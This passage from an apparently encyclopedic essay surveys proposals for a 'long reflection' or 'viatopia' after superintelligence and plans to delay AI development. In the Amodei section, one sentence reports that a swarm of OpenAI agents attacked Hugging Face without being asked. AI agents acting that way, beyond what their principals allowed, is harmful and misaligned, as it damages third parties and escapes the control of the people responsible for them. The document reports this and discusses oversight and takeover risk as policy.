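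They could instead keep the treaty in force until both countries agree on a replacement. The stronger country could no longer gain by waiting for the treaty to end, but whichever country liked the existing terms could block any change, and a temporary treaty might become permanent. As a compromise, they could extend the treaty automatically for a few years and let neutral arbitrators settle the terms if negotiations fail.

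The last measure is to slow the intelligence explosion, which would delay many decisions at once. But each country would fear that its rival was secretly racing ahead. MacAskill hopes spying will make cheating easy to spot, so that rivals can respond and cooperation can last. Leaders may also dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since it could drive them from power. A country with a long lead could slow down by keeping humans involved in AI research and not pooling its companies' computing power, and still stay ahead. Governments could also limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which is easier to check than changes to software.

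But a lead long enough to allow a pause might also be long enough to dominate the world, so this measure can undermine efforts to prevent autocracy. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or one leading country with power spread among many companies and institutions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says that a project run by several countries might have more room to pause but might also be slower and more bureaucratic.

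In January 2026, Forethought also published MacAskill's plan for an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that point. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, and together the delegates would draft treaties on new weapons, space, AI rights, the protection of democracy and any other issues that had come up. By then they would have better AI advice and a clearer idea of what was happening.

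A month is little time to write treaties on so many subjects. MacAskill expects most of the drafting to happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions, and says that the delegates could extend the pause. The plan works best if the explosion takes months or a few years and the United States is more than a month ahead. The plan would do little to restrain the leading country afterwards unless the treaties gave others a way to enforce them. MacAskill does not intend to develop the idea further himself.

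### Bad rules and bad choices

People writing rules today may write worse ones than better informed people would later. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own example of drug research supports this objection, as does how long past space law has lasted. A poorly designed temporary body might also gather staff and supporters who keep it going. MacAskill replies that new rules should protect a later decision and expire by default. This is convincing for a ban on claiming star systems, which people could lift once they had a better plan, but less so for rules that change who has power, since those who gain it will resist giving it back.

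Doing nothing can also lock in an outcome. Without any agreement, MacAskill expects space resources to go to whoever seizes them first. Rules written now only have to improve on that outcome, and a simple rule against seizure may well do so.

An enforcement body strong enough to stop a superpower from claiming asteroids might also be strong enough to abuse its position. Proposals to delay superintelligence face the same problem, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists some authoritarian risk among the drawbacks of its plan. The best safeguard is to give such a body little power beyond preventing a few irreversible acts.

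Rulers may also think it reckless to leave values open. MacAskill points out that a democrat would fear a later fascist takeover and a fascist would fear democracy. Each has a reason to entrench their own system. Even a shared minimum of moral rules could grow into something stricter. This problem has no complete answer. Most people would want some things settled for good, such as a ban on slavery, so the aim has to be to settle as little as possible permanently.

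The most serious objection to keeping options open is that people may still choose badly. They might be selfish, stop reflecting too soon, or fail to reach agreements that everyone would prefer. By MacAskill's estimates, avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes is much easier than choosing well afterwards.

### Whether to prepare for the shortest timelines

Those estimates come from MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They asked whether effort has more effect if it prepares for AI arriving very soon. They considered worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and distinguished two kinds of benefit:

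- reducing the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one
- improving that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover

They compared futures without a takeover by estimating the chance of passing each of four tests. Each percentage assumes success on the tests above it, and the last row is the product of all four.

| Test | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
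|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up with almost all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people start with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining do not fail | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

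Forethought's published totals for 2045 are slightly different, at 14% for Taylor and 4.3% for MacAskill, but 2035 still comes out best for both. Very short timelines bring a greater danger that a few people seize power. Both authors think China is more likely to lead if timelines are long, and they expect power to be more concentrated there. Much of the result depends on this judgement about China, so readers who disagree with it may reach a different conclusion.

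Misused options are a serious problem in MacAskill's 2035 column, which gives about an 84% chance of passing the first two tests and then about an 8% chance of passing the other two. Taylor gives about 77% and 36%. Both think that people who still have a choice would probably fail to make the most of it, but MacAskill's estimate of their chance of success is less than a quarter of Taylor's.

Because the future is worth more on a 2035 timeline than on a 2027 one, cutting takeover risk by one point on the 2035 timeline is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce risk by that much more on the 2027 timeline, since fewer people are working on the shortest timelines. They think donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard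 to spend well in a year or two.

For work to improve the future if there is no takeover, which includes most measures to preserve options, they tentatively favour worlds in which AI research is automated around 2045. A takeover is less likely in those worlds, so the future this work aims to improve is more likely to happen. They are unsure whether people could improve that future more or less than they could on shorter timelines.

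These comparisons leave out how likely each date is. If work aimed at 2045 does 20% more good, but AI is twice as likely to arrive around 2035, preparing for 2035 is better. MacAskill and Taylor call their figures rough and say that estimating them on a different day could have changed which timeline looked best.

They also point out that people concerned with AI safety now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and may lose the influence those ties give them if governments or Chinese developers take over. That gives even people who expect superintelligence to be decades away a reason to start soon on rules such as requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup.

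## Aiming for a society on track instead of a period of reflection

MacAskill and Taylor's estimates imply that keeping options open is not enough, because people who still had every option would probably waste them. Someone also has to ask what kind of society would choose well. Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill have both tried to describe such a society. In their accounts, reflection is part of a condition that a society can be in, for two years or for ever, and no longer a stage that humanity passes through.

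### Why good decisions might last

Many people who worry about the long-term future have followed the maxipok principle, Nick Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the chance of an "OK" outcome, one without an existential catastrophe. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt accepted the rule but thought it incomplete, because a world could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what it might have been. He thought people would almost certainly need a good process of reflection to help steer them towards a great future.

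Nobody can aim at such a future directly, because people can't predict that far ahead. Cotton-Barratt roughly estimates that people can make detailed plans for less than twenty years ahead, and can hardly predict the effects of their actions past a thousand years, or much sooner if technology speeds up. The exceptions are actions that affect whether the world enters a state that is very hard to leave. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to such a state its basin of attraction, like a river's catchment, where all the rain ends up in the same river. Human extinction is permanent, so work to prevent it has predictable effects even a million years from now.

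Cotton-Barratt suggested that good decision-making may have a basin too. A society that examined its own aims and corrected its mistakes would want its successors to be at least as good at this as it was. It could start with flawed views and still eventually reach something great. He called this basin good reflective governance. Much as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, people would use each period of power to secure the next, but they would be protecting a way of correcting decisions instead of one set of decisions.

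He avoided the term "long reflection" because he was not sure that reflection would be a distinct phase. It might continue into the far future as new, perhaps local, questions came up. For example, settlers around another star might have to decide how to treat a kind of mind that nobody on Earth had imagined. If reflection does continue, humanity needs institutions that let people keep reflecting while they build.

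The weak point is the width of the basin, since Cotton-Barratt offered only an intuition that it was not vanishingly narrow. He also pointed out that bad processes can be reflective and stable. A thoughtful AI that only wanted to make paperclips would reflect carefully on how to make more of them, and a dictatorship could deliberate for centuries and still miss something valuable. So the starting values matter, and nobody has a full list of the ones a society needs. He worried more about leaving out an essential ingredient than about including too many, because a good process can discard what it does not need. But he allowed that a few ingredients might corrupt the process from inside.

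For these reasons he advised against committing to any particular version of reflective governance within the next couple of decades. He preferred to encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, so that the world would be more likely to enter the basin later. He deliberately left AI out of that argument, and short timelines make it harder to defend. If superintelligence arrives in ten years, the world may enter one basin or another during the period when he thought it was too early to choose.

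By March 2025, Owen Cotton-Barratt sounded more hurried. In one of his *Quick takes*, he called the situation "sort of a race" to get a good process to steer the world before a bad one does. He expected the good process to need more powerful tools for reasoning and coordination. Because these tools would also help people avoid extinction, he ranked work on them above work that would improve the future without making it more secure, such as spreading good values.

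### Who gets to steer

The idea of a race comes from a broader account of history in *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024). In that account, physics gave rise to biological evolution, which gave rise to culture, and nobody planned either step. Humans can look ahead, but so far they steer well only on small and medium scales, as in a vaccination campaign. Most large outcomes still come from forces that nobody chose. For instance, many people like to eat meat, and markets have met that demand with factory farms that many people find repugnant.

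Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call farsighted effort on behalf of preferences about the big picture "deliberate steering". If a person, state or coalition became good enough at steering to decide which new social and technological forces could arise, it could prevent any from displacing it, and its influence might never end. They call this shift the Choice Transition and think it will very probably happen at some point.

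It requires a powerful actor that understands long-run consequences, cares about them and can coordinate well enough to act. The world as a whole now falls far short on all three. AI could change that by improving forecasts and negotiating agreements that are too slow or too delicate for people to reach. It could also concentrate power, partly because governments that no longer depend on workers have less reason to share it with them. If AI also automates research, the transition might come soon after transformative AI and be quick. However, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas mention that fierce competition among highly optimised AI systems could squeeze out deliberate choice, at least for a while.

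The Choice Transition can be good or terrible, because either a liberal democracy with well-informed voters or an immortal dictator could complete it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe the long reflection as a natural thing to do shortly afterwards, since people cannot safely postpone a decision while forces beyond anyone's control are determining the outcome. This adds a condition to Ord's order of events, because a long reflection would require both low existential risk and someone with the power to keep the world from drifting while people thought. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition will gain that power before any single actor can seize it. They did not think this was feasible in 2024, but thought it might become so in time.

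One reader replied that the essay had understated the difficulty. The older forces are all forms of competition, the reader argued, so permanent steering would mean controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition among ideas inside the steering body. Learning seems to need variation and selection, so blind power-seeking remains possible as long as a civilisation wants to get better at anything. This is also a serious problem for reflective governance, because a society that reflects has to let ideas compete, and the catchiest may win. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and objects to central steering itself.

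### What MacAskill means by viatopia

MacAskill named a similar idea "viatopia". Introducing Forethought's series of essays on better futures in August 2025, he described it as "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". He thought it would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful processes for major decisions.

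In January he gave the idea its own essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which he also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). The essay defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future" and leaves open what such a future would be like. The August wording describes a society that is able to guide itself, though it might never do so. The January wording is stricter in one way, because it concerns where a society is likely to end up, but a society could meet it without guiding itself at all, for instance if benevolent machines made the decisions.

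The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill argues that people can recognise a good stopping point on a journey without knowing where the journey ends. A teenager with no career in mind still benefits from an education, and walkers lost in the wilderness do well to climb to a spot with a better view.

Utopianism means working out what the ideal society would be and then aiming for it. Since Plato, writers have designed societies they considered perfect but later readers find horrible, and MacAskill expects that today's designs would look no better to our wiser descendants.

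Protopianism means solving the most urgent problems one at a time, without aiming for a grand destination. The futurist Kevin Kelly coined the word for what the philosopher Karl Popper had called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees much in its favour but thinks it will fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to rank them. He compares it to climbing a hill by always taking the next step up, which may leave the climber on a low summit.

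To say what a viatopia would contain, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that whole societies have primary goods too:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
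- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

A society also needs to be able to steer, and for that he lists five further conditions:

- a wide variety of futures remains possible
- people are able and willing to reflect on their values
- collective deliberation works in such a way that better arguments win over time
- decision-making helps people get what they value as fully as possible
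- the whole arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it

He calls the lists provisional. Moral pluralism, which he had named in August, no longer has an entry of its own, while abundance, trade and stability are new.

In this scheme, the long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could look like. Others involve much less central deliberation. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" consists of many communities with different ideals, which people can leave at will and which cannot impose their vision on one another. In the "morally exploratory world" of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, people's free choices let the best societies win out over time. MacAskill also thinks it unwise to build a long duration into the idea of the reflection, because superintelligence might shorten it.

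### Half of the best

In a footnote that makes the definition exact, MacAskill imagines ranking the ways things could go, as judged from today, and calls the outcome at the 99.99th percentile a "best feasible outcome". A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

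Some made-up cases show how this works, with the best feasible outcome worth 100.

| Society | Chances | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and safe, but chooses badly | 30% chance of 90, 70% chance of 10 | 34 | No |
| Free and safe, and chooses well | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 10 | 58 | Yes |
| Chooses well, but risks a horrific future | 60% chance of 90, 30% chance of 10, 10% chance of −100 | 47 | No |
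| Has already settled everything for good | Certainty of 55 | 55 | Yes |

The last society meets the definition even though it keeps no options open and has stopped reflecting. So MacAskill's steering conditions are his guesses about what usually makes a near-best future likely, rather than part of the definition. He defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so people can rate a future lower because of how it came about. Someone who thinks that no future imposed by a dictator could be near-best can score the last society much lower. For moral views that don't treat value as a quantity, he suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

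Under this definition, a world that had kept its options open would still be a long way from being on track, by MacAskill's own figures. He estimates that, on a 2035 timeline, a world that has avoided both extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes has about an 8% chance of passing the remaining tests. For such a world to count as a viatopia, the other 92% of its futures would have to be worth, on average, about 46% of the best. MacAskill can hardly expect them to be worth that much, since he has argued since 2018 that a modest moral mistake could lose most of the future's value.

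### Knowing the direction without the destination

Since nobody can consult the well-informed observer in the definition, people would have to judge from visible signs whether a society was on track. In a comment on the essay, David Mathers asked why they would be any better at this than at describing utopia. If they are no better, he argued, replacing utopian plans with viatopian ones is useless or even harmful.

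MacAskill's examples do not fully answer the objection. Parents know that education keeps a teenager's options open because they have seen how other teenagers turned out, but nobody has seen how other civilisations fared after the arrival of superintelligence. Planning for an intermediate stage also has a bad precedent. Marxists described the dictatorship of the proletariat as a temporary stage on the way to a classless society, whose details they mostly declined to specify, and in the Soviet Union that stage lasted about seventy years.

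Still, the two questions are not equally hard. People with opposed ideals can agree that a nuclear war would set all of them back, and they can check whether voters can still remove a government or whether scientists can publish unwelcome results. These checks can show that a society has gone off track, but not that it is on track, because a society could pass all of them and still reason its way to something awful.

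The conditions about reflection are the hardest to check. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and the foundations of philosophy, replied to MacAskill that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If so, they will also disagree about whether the better arguments are winning. He thinks that most people lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that much of moral life is a competition for status, which people avoid admitting because it would lower their status. In his view, fixing this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it.

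Dai's standard is probably too high for a stopping point. Science has progressed even though scientists also disagree about method. But scientists can run experiments, and nobody knows of an equivalent for questions of value. Until someone finds one, "better arguments win" is more a hope than a condition a government could try to meet.

### Conditions that pull apart

MacAskill's list includes both stability and open options, which conflict. To make a viatopia hard to overturn, its founders would have to entrench something, such as a constitution or an AI system that enforces one, and later people could not easily undo that choice. If the founders left it open to change, a would-be dictator could undo it too. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a June 2026 survey of proposals for life after advanced AI, raises the related question of what would stop a society that is supposed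 to keep its options open from drifting into lock-in anyway.

The survey groups viatopia and the long reflection as "waypoint futures" and finds that both have the same central conflict that short timelines exposed in Ord's plan. People would very probably have to make large, irreversible decisions to become safe enough to think about those decisions. Viatopia softens this conflict without removing it, because it is a condition that can come in degrees. A society might lower its risk a little, improve its institutions a little, and use the better institutions to decide how to lower the risk further. Ord's original version of the long reflection required safety before the thinking began.

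Abundance also conflicts with low risk, because the AI that could make everyone rich could also help someone build weapons or seize power. The usual answer is to speed up safe uses and slow down dangerous ones. That works when the uses are separate, as with a better vaccine and a better missile, but a system that is good at biological research may be able to do both safe and dangerous work.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned the word "intermediate", asking why a viatopia should ever end. The reader would rather have a society that always keeps its options open than one that commits to a grand vision that later proves narrow and sad. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's unending reflection. But some good things require irreversible commitments. A society that never made any could not have children or let settlers leave for other stars. A workable version would forbid only commitments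 that rule out nearly everything else.

### Would it change any decision?

A commenter named Simon asked MacAskill for examples where viatopian and protopian thinking would lead to different actions, since protopians, who solve problems one by one, also want wealth, knowledge and safety. Nobody in the discussion addressed the question, but the definition suggests an answer.

Suppose that slowing AI for five years would raise the chance of a near-best future from 50% to 51%. If the future lasts a million years of roughly equal worth, the delay loses 0.0005% of its value, far less than the expected gain. A viatopian would accept the delay. A protopian might refuse because of the people who would die of cancer in those five years. Someone who only wants safety would accept the delay if the extra point came from a lower risk of extinction, but would have no reason to wait if it came from better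 public deliberation. People who think they owe more to those alive now than to distant generations can reject this calculation.

MacAskill's conditions for viatopia also count against some things that are compatible with ordinary safety and freedom. One is an AI adviser that always agrees with its user, which is legal, popular and not dangerous in the ordinary sense, but weakens people's ability to question their values. Another is a fair vote to make today's laws unchangeable, which respects freedom and might even reduce conflict.

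Simon suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm others, and let the future emerge from trade. Ord replied that economists' theorems support a weaker conclusion. Under the first, a market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but at that point one person could still live in luxury and eight billion in misery. Under the second, markets can reach the best of these points if wealth is first redistributed, possibly on an enormous scale, and much of the good result would then come from the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. His larger point was that societies may not need new institutions, and that existing ones are a sensible place to start.

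Even a fair market gives people more of what they already want, so a rich and equal society of people with Kant's prejudices would get a future shaped by those prejudices. Viatopia addresses this by making good values an aim alongside the familiar ones of prosperity and safety.

However, the lists don't weigh the conditions against each other. MacAskill opens his case by asking whether to speed AI up to increase abundance or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Both sides can point to an item on his list, and choosing between them requires estimating the odds. Mathers noticed that the essay also omits the concentration of wealth or power, though MacAskill discusses that danger at length elsewhere and gives it a large role in his estimates.

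MacAskill promised further essays describing concretely what viatopia might look like. By June 2026, Forethought had listed a dozen later articles by him, on subjects from world government to the character of AI systems, but none explicitly about viatopia. The international convention he proposed the same January would give the idea an institution, though only for the first months of an intelligence explosion.

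His work on AI character comes closer to everyday decisions. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, he discussed giving AI systems a broad goal in which power is widely distributed, AI systems are not in charge and people are able to reflect. He thinks that training on human writing may push AI towards having some goal, so a broad and decent one might take the place of a random one. He would also like AI to help people think through ethical problems without announcing that one moral theory is true. He accepts that an AI with no goals of its own may be safer, and says that only evidence can settle the matter. If companies adopted his suggestion, something like viatopia would become a design target for software as well as a guide for governments.

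### Winning people over

Most people have little interest in spending centuries on moral philosophy, and the writer Jordan Arel thinks viatopia can avoid this problem. In *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), he argues that a full reflection on the best future has to win support twice. People must agree to it before making changes that are hard to reverse, and they must then act on its conclusions. He expects that a proposal to let superintelligent minds decide the fate of the galaxies would sound alien to nearly everyone.

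A viatopia could start with things people already want. Arel would have AI first provide food, shelter, health care and financial security for all. With those needs met, he expects people to turn to education, peace, relationships and meaning, and in time to the long-run future, much as in Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Campaigners would not have to mention the distant future. He argues that most people are satisfied once they have enough. Those who want to live in a modest utopia for ever could be guaranteed that they can, because space holds far more resources than they could use. In return, nobody would leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until people had reflected fully and could decide together.

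He sees the AI companies as allies. Several of their leaders signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for sharing the benefits of AI widely. This is weak support because signing is easy, and Arel himself mentions the worry that companies use such statements to look responsible while competition pushes them to act otherwise.

He lists several obstacles. People may keep wanting more as they get richer. Groups that have the most children could outgrow the rest, which would work against moral progress over many generations. People with ample resources and long lives could hold on to bad values indefinitely. He also describes a "chicken and egg problem", in which nobody can reward moral progress without already knowing what counts as progress.

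No one has tested the argument on the public. Voters who supported abundance would later discover that their leaders had meant it as the first step towards deciding the future of the galaxy, with a ban on leaving the solar system in the meantime. They could object that a society built on open deliberation had begun without telling them its full aims. Arel's guarantee for modest lives helps only if people know the rest of the bargain when they accept it.

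Another reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that any "we" exists to agree on such things. If people could have a productive discussion about where to go, the reader wrote, they would already have had it. Ord's use of "we" drew the same complaint. Viatopia requires less agreement than a planned reflection, because people can want abundance and peace for different reasons. But its supporters would eventually have to persuade people to give something up, such as a military lead, and a shared desire for abundance will not be enough for that.

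### Getting there

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the proposals by what they rely on:

| Kind of future | What it relies on | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance makes cooperation pay | Huge wealth, cheap negotiation, and defence that is easier than attack | A last scramble for position before the wealth arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Many ways of life, with a right to leave any of them | Enforcing that right against far stronger parties |
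| Waypoint futures, including viatopia and the long reflection | Keeping options open while people learn more | Deciding when the reflection is done |
| Cosmic bargains | A deal in which AI successors leave humanity part of the universe | Finding a reason for the stronger side to agree |
| Preference extrapolation | AI that works out what people would want if they knew more | Checking that it worked this out correctly |

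These ideas can overlap. Abundance and easy negotiation might be how a society reaches viatopia, and a cosmic bargain might be what it eventually chooses. Liberal pluralism differs from viatopia mainly in treating freedom as possibly permanent, while viatopia keeps options open so that society can make a better decision later.

The survey's main criticism is that nearly all of these visions describe a desirable state but not much of the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing fast, the institutions for cooperation don't exist yet and it is unsettled who will hold power. This omission is especially awkward for viatopia, because the word describes a place on the way to somewhere else and MacAskill has not yet described how to reach it. The only kind of work that the survey finds useful for almost every vision is building better tools for reasoning and coordination, which Cotton-Barratt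 also arrived at.

Tristan Katz objected to the whole project in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He argued that if superintelligence will change the world as much as the evolution of life did, and within years, then the risks are immense and the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe. He compared the essay to describing a good nuclear future just before the bomb was invented, without saying that the world should hold off on building it. He thought a vision of success might make the danger look acceptable.

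Jonas Hallgren answered that this depends on whether anyone can stop or slow the technology. He added that people respond better to something specific they could do than to being told what not to do. Both could be right, since a viatopia needs very low catastrophic risk and a delay may be the only way to get it. If governments can delay superintelligence, they can use the extra years to build the institutions on MacAskill's list; otherwise, those institutions will have to be working by the time it arrives.

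## Delaying superintelligence so that people can reflect first

Compressing the reflection, protecting options and aiming for viatopia are all ways of adapting to an early superintelligence. The alternative is to delay it. People could then reflect before taking irreversible steps, as Ord proposed, and do the thinking themselves at their own speed.

MacAskill counts slowing the intelligence explosion as one useful measure among several, but some writers consider it the top priority. Most of them want the extra time to make AI safe, and few want it to work out what AI should be used for. A delay long enough for safety may be far too short for reflection.

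### A pause to decide what comes next

In a March 2024 comment on Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List*, Wei Dai suggested that humanity might pause AI development and have a "long (or even short!) reflection" about what to do next. It could then resume development, or first do something else, such as paying for intelligence enhancement for everyone who wants it. His example was embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose among embryos by their genes. Dai doubted that most people could fully understand the topics on Aldred's list, and he hoped that enhancement would let more of them take part in deciding the future.

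In MacAskill's original version, powerful AI came first and humanity reflected afterwards with its help. Dai puts the reflection first and includes whether to build superintelligence among the questions to decide. That decision might be quick, but a pause that relied on embryo selection would have to last for decades, because the children would need about twenty years to grow up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have a narrower version of the same idea. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with a small team of genetically engineered geniuses guiding the transition. This would leave the hardest thinking to a few people, whereas Dai wants enhancement to widen participation.

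By July 2026 Dai was unhappy with the ideas of a pause and a long reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he asks of a pause, "until when, and for what purpose?" The usual answer is to make AI safer, but he thinks humans are not yet fit to build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He objects that the idea of a long reflection makes lack of time sound like the main problem. He argues that people have no workable moral theory, don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-range strategy, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments.

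He would therefore preserve the conditions under which people have slowly improved, and keep anyone from gaining the power to end that progress, until humanity can justify reshaping the universe. He accepts that this may never succeed. His proposal is the closest in length to the original long reflection, but it is hard to see who could tell when the correction was complete, because people who misjudge their own competence are poor judges of when they have become competent.

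Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar position by a more political route in *The choice before us* (2025). He argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence on the present course. He wants hard global limits that keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level, and he expects the AI industry to thrive within them by making tools for medicine, research and everyday use. People could still decide to go further, but only with strong safety guarantees and after "a meaningful global dialogue". Deliberation is therefore a formal part of the plan, although Aguirre does not specify who would take part or how they would decide.

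### Stopping until it is safe

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began shifting from technical research towards policy in mid-2023. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor advanced AI development and stop it on demand. The world would later use it to impose a Halt, lasting until researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think reaching that point might take decades.

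Governments that disagree about the danger can still agree to first build the ability to stop AI development, because having that ability does not commit them to using it. It would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI. It would be useful for reflection too, since a society can act on a decision to wait only if it is able to stop.

Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three other paths: a US government project to reach superintelligence first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under a Halt and high under both the US project and light regulation. For the danger of bad lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship, they give the Halt a middling rating, the same as light regulation and the standoff, and only the US project does worse. Supporters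 of reflection care especially about lock-in, so for them the Halt is a good way to gain time but not enough to protect the choices that follow. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the Halt's drawbacks.

### Slowing down by a year or two

In 2026 the idea of slowing down also gained support inside the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies should limit how fast they improve their models. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination. He says "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress.

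Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for alignment. He argues mainly from safety. He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good, but he does not build his plan around it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic would begin with 14 days, as an experiment. The wait would stop AI systems from designing their successors at full speed, but researchers could keep working with the previous model.

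The delay would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day waiting period, if kept in place throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle values from very wide ranges.

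Eli Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the slower speed to 85 km/h.

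Even Amodei's full two years would be 1% of a reflection lasting two centuries, and 0.02% of MacAskill's ten thousand years. That is enough time for a serious international negotiation, and perhaps for a first round of public debate, but not for trying out new ways of living and learning from the results.

### What reflection needs from a delay

Extra time helps safety researchers once they have something to study. That is why Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Moral reflection doesn't depend on the models in the same way. People could have begun debating who should own other star systems, or whether a digital mind can have rights, long before 2023.

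However, a delay won't help people reflect if they carry on as they would have without it. A body with the standing to deliberate on behalf of many countries has to organise the reflection, and there must be a rule for how its conclusions affect the decision to resume development.

Outside evaluators in AI companies can't fill that role. They can check whether a company follows its safety practices, but they have no mandate to say what superintelligence should be used for. Dai suggested in a comment that anyone designing institutions for a reflection should study failed attempts as well as successes like the US Constitution, since looking only at successes makes such efforts seem to work more often than they do.

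Setting a rule for resuming development is even harder. For safety, developers can base the decision on tests. Bostrom models this with an AI system whose chance of causing catastrophe is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system again each time safety work cuts the danger by a fifth, and a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed date doesn't allow. But the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

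Nobody has a comparable test for whether people have reflected enough. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral philosophy, pointed out in another comment on Aldred's list that a person might still feel uncertain however long they reflect. A society that waited for certainty might therefore wait forever. A fixed deadline would avoid this but would reward any group that stalled until time ran out.

A more workable rule would require countries to settle only the decisions that superintelligence would make hard to reverse. They might agree to resume development once they had settled who would control the system, what it must refuse to do and how later generations could change its instructions. Other questions could stay open, as in Ord's plan.

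The proposals differ widely on all three conditions. This section includes MacAskill's international convention, which grew out of his work on preserving options, because it is the clearest about who would deliberate.

| Proposal | Length of delay | Who deliberates | When development resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's comment on *Long Reflection Reading List* | Long or short | Humanity, perhaps with enhanced intelligence | If people decide that it should |
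| *The Long (Self-)Correction* | Very long, with no fixed end | Society as a whole, gradually | When people can justify reshaping the universe |
| Aguirre | No fixed end | A global dialogue | If people choose to, with strong safety guarantees |
| Barnett and Scher | Possibly decades | Governments and researchers, mainly about safety | When researchers are justifiably confident of avoiding catastrophe |
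| Lifland | Many years | Governments, especially those of the US and China | When developers know with high confidence how to build it safely |
| Amodei | A year or two | The public, while evaluators check safety | Development slows but does not stop |
| MacAskill's convention | A month, unless delegates extend it | National delegates | When the pause ends |

The plans that allow the most time give the least detail about who would deliberate, and the plan that defines a deliberating body most clearly allows only a month's pause. These plans could be combined, with delegates meeting during a long halt and making their agreement on the hard-to-reverse decisions a condition for ending it.

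### Rivals who do not stop

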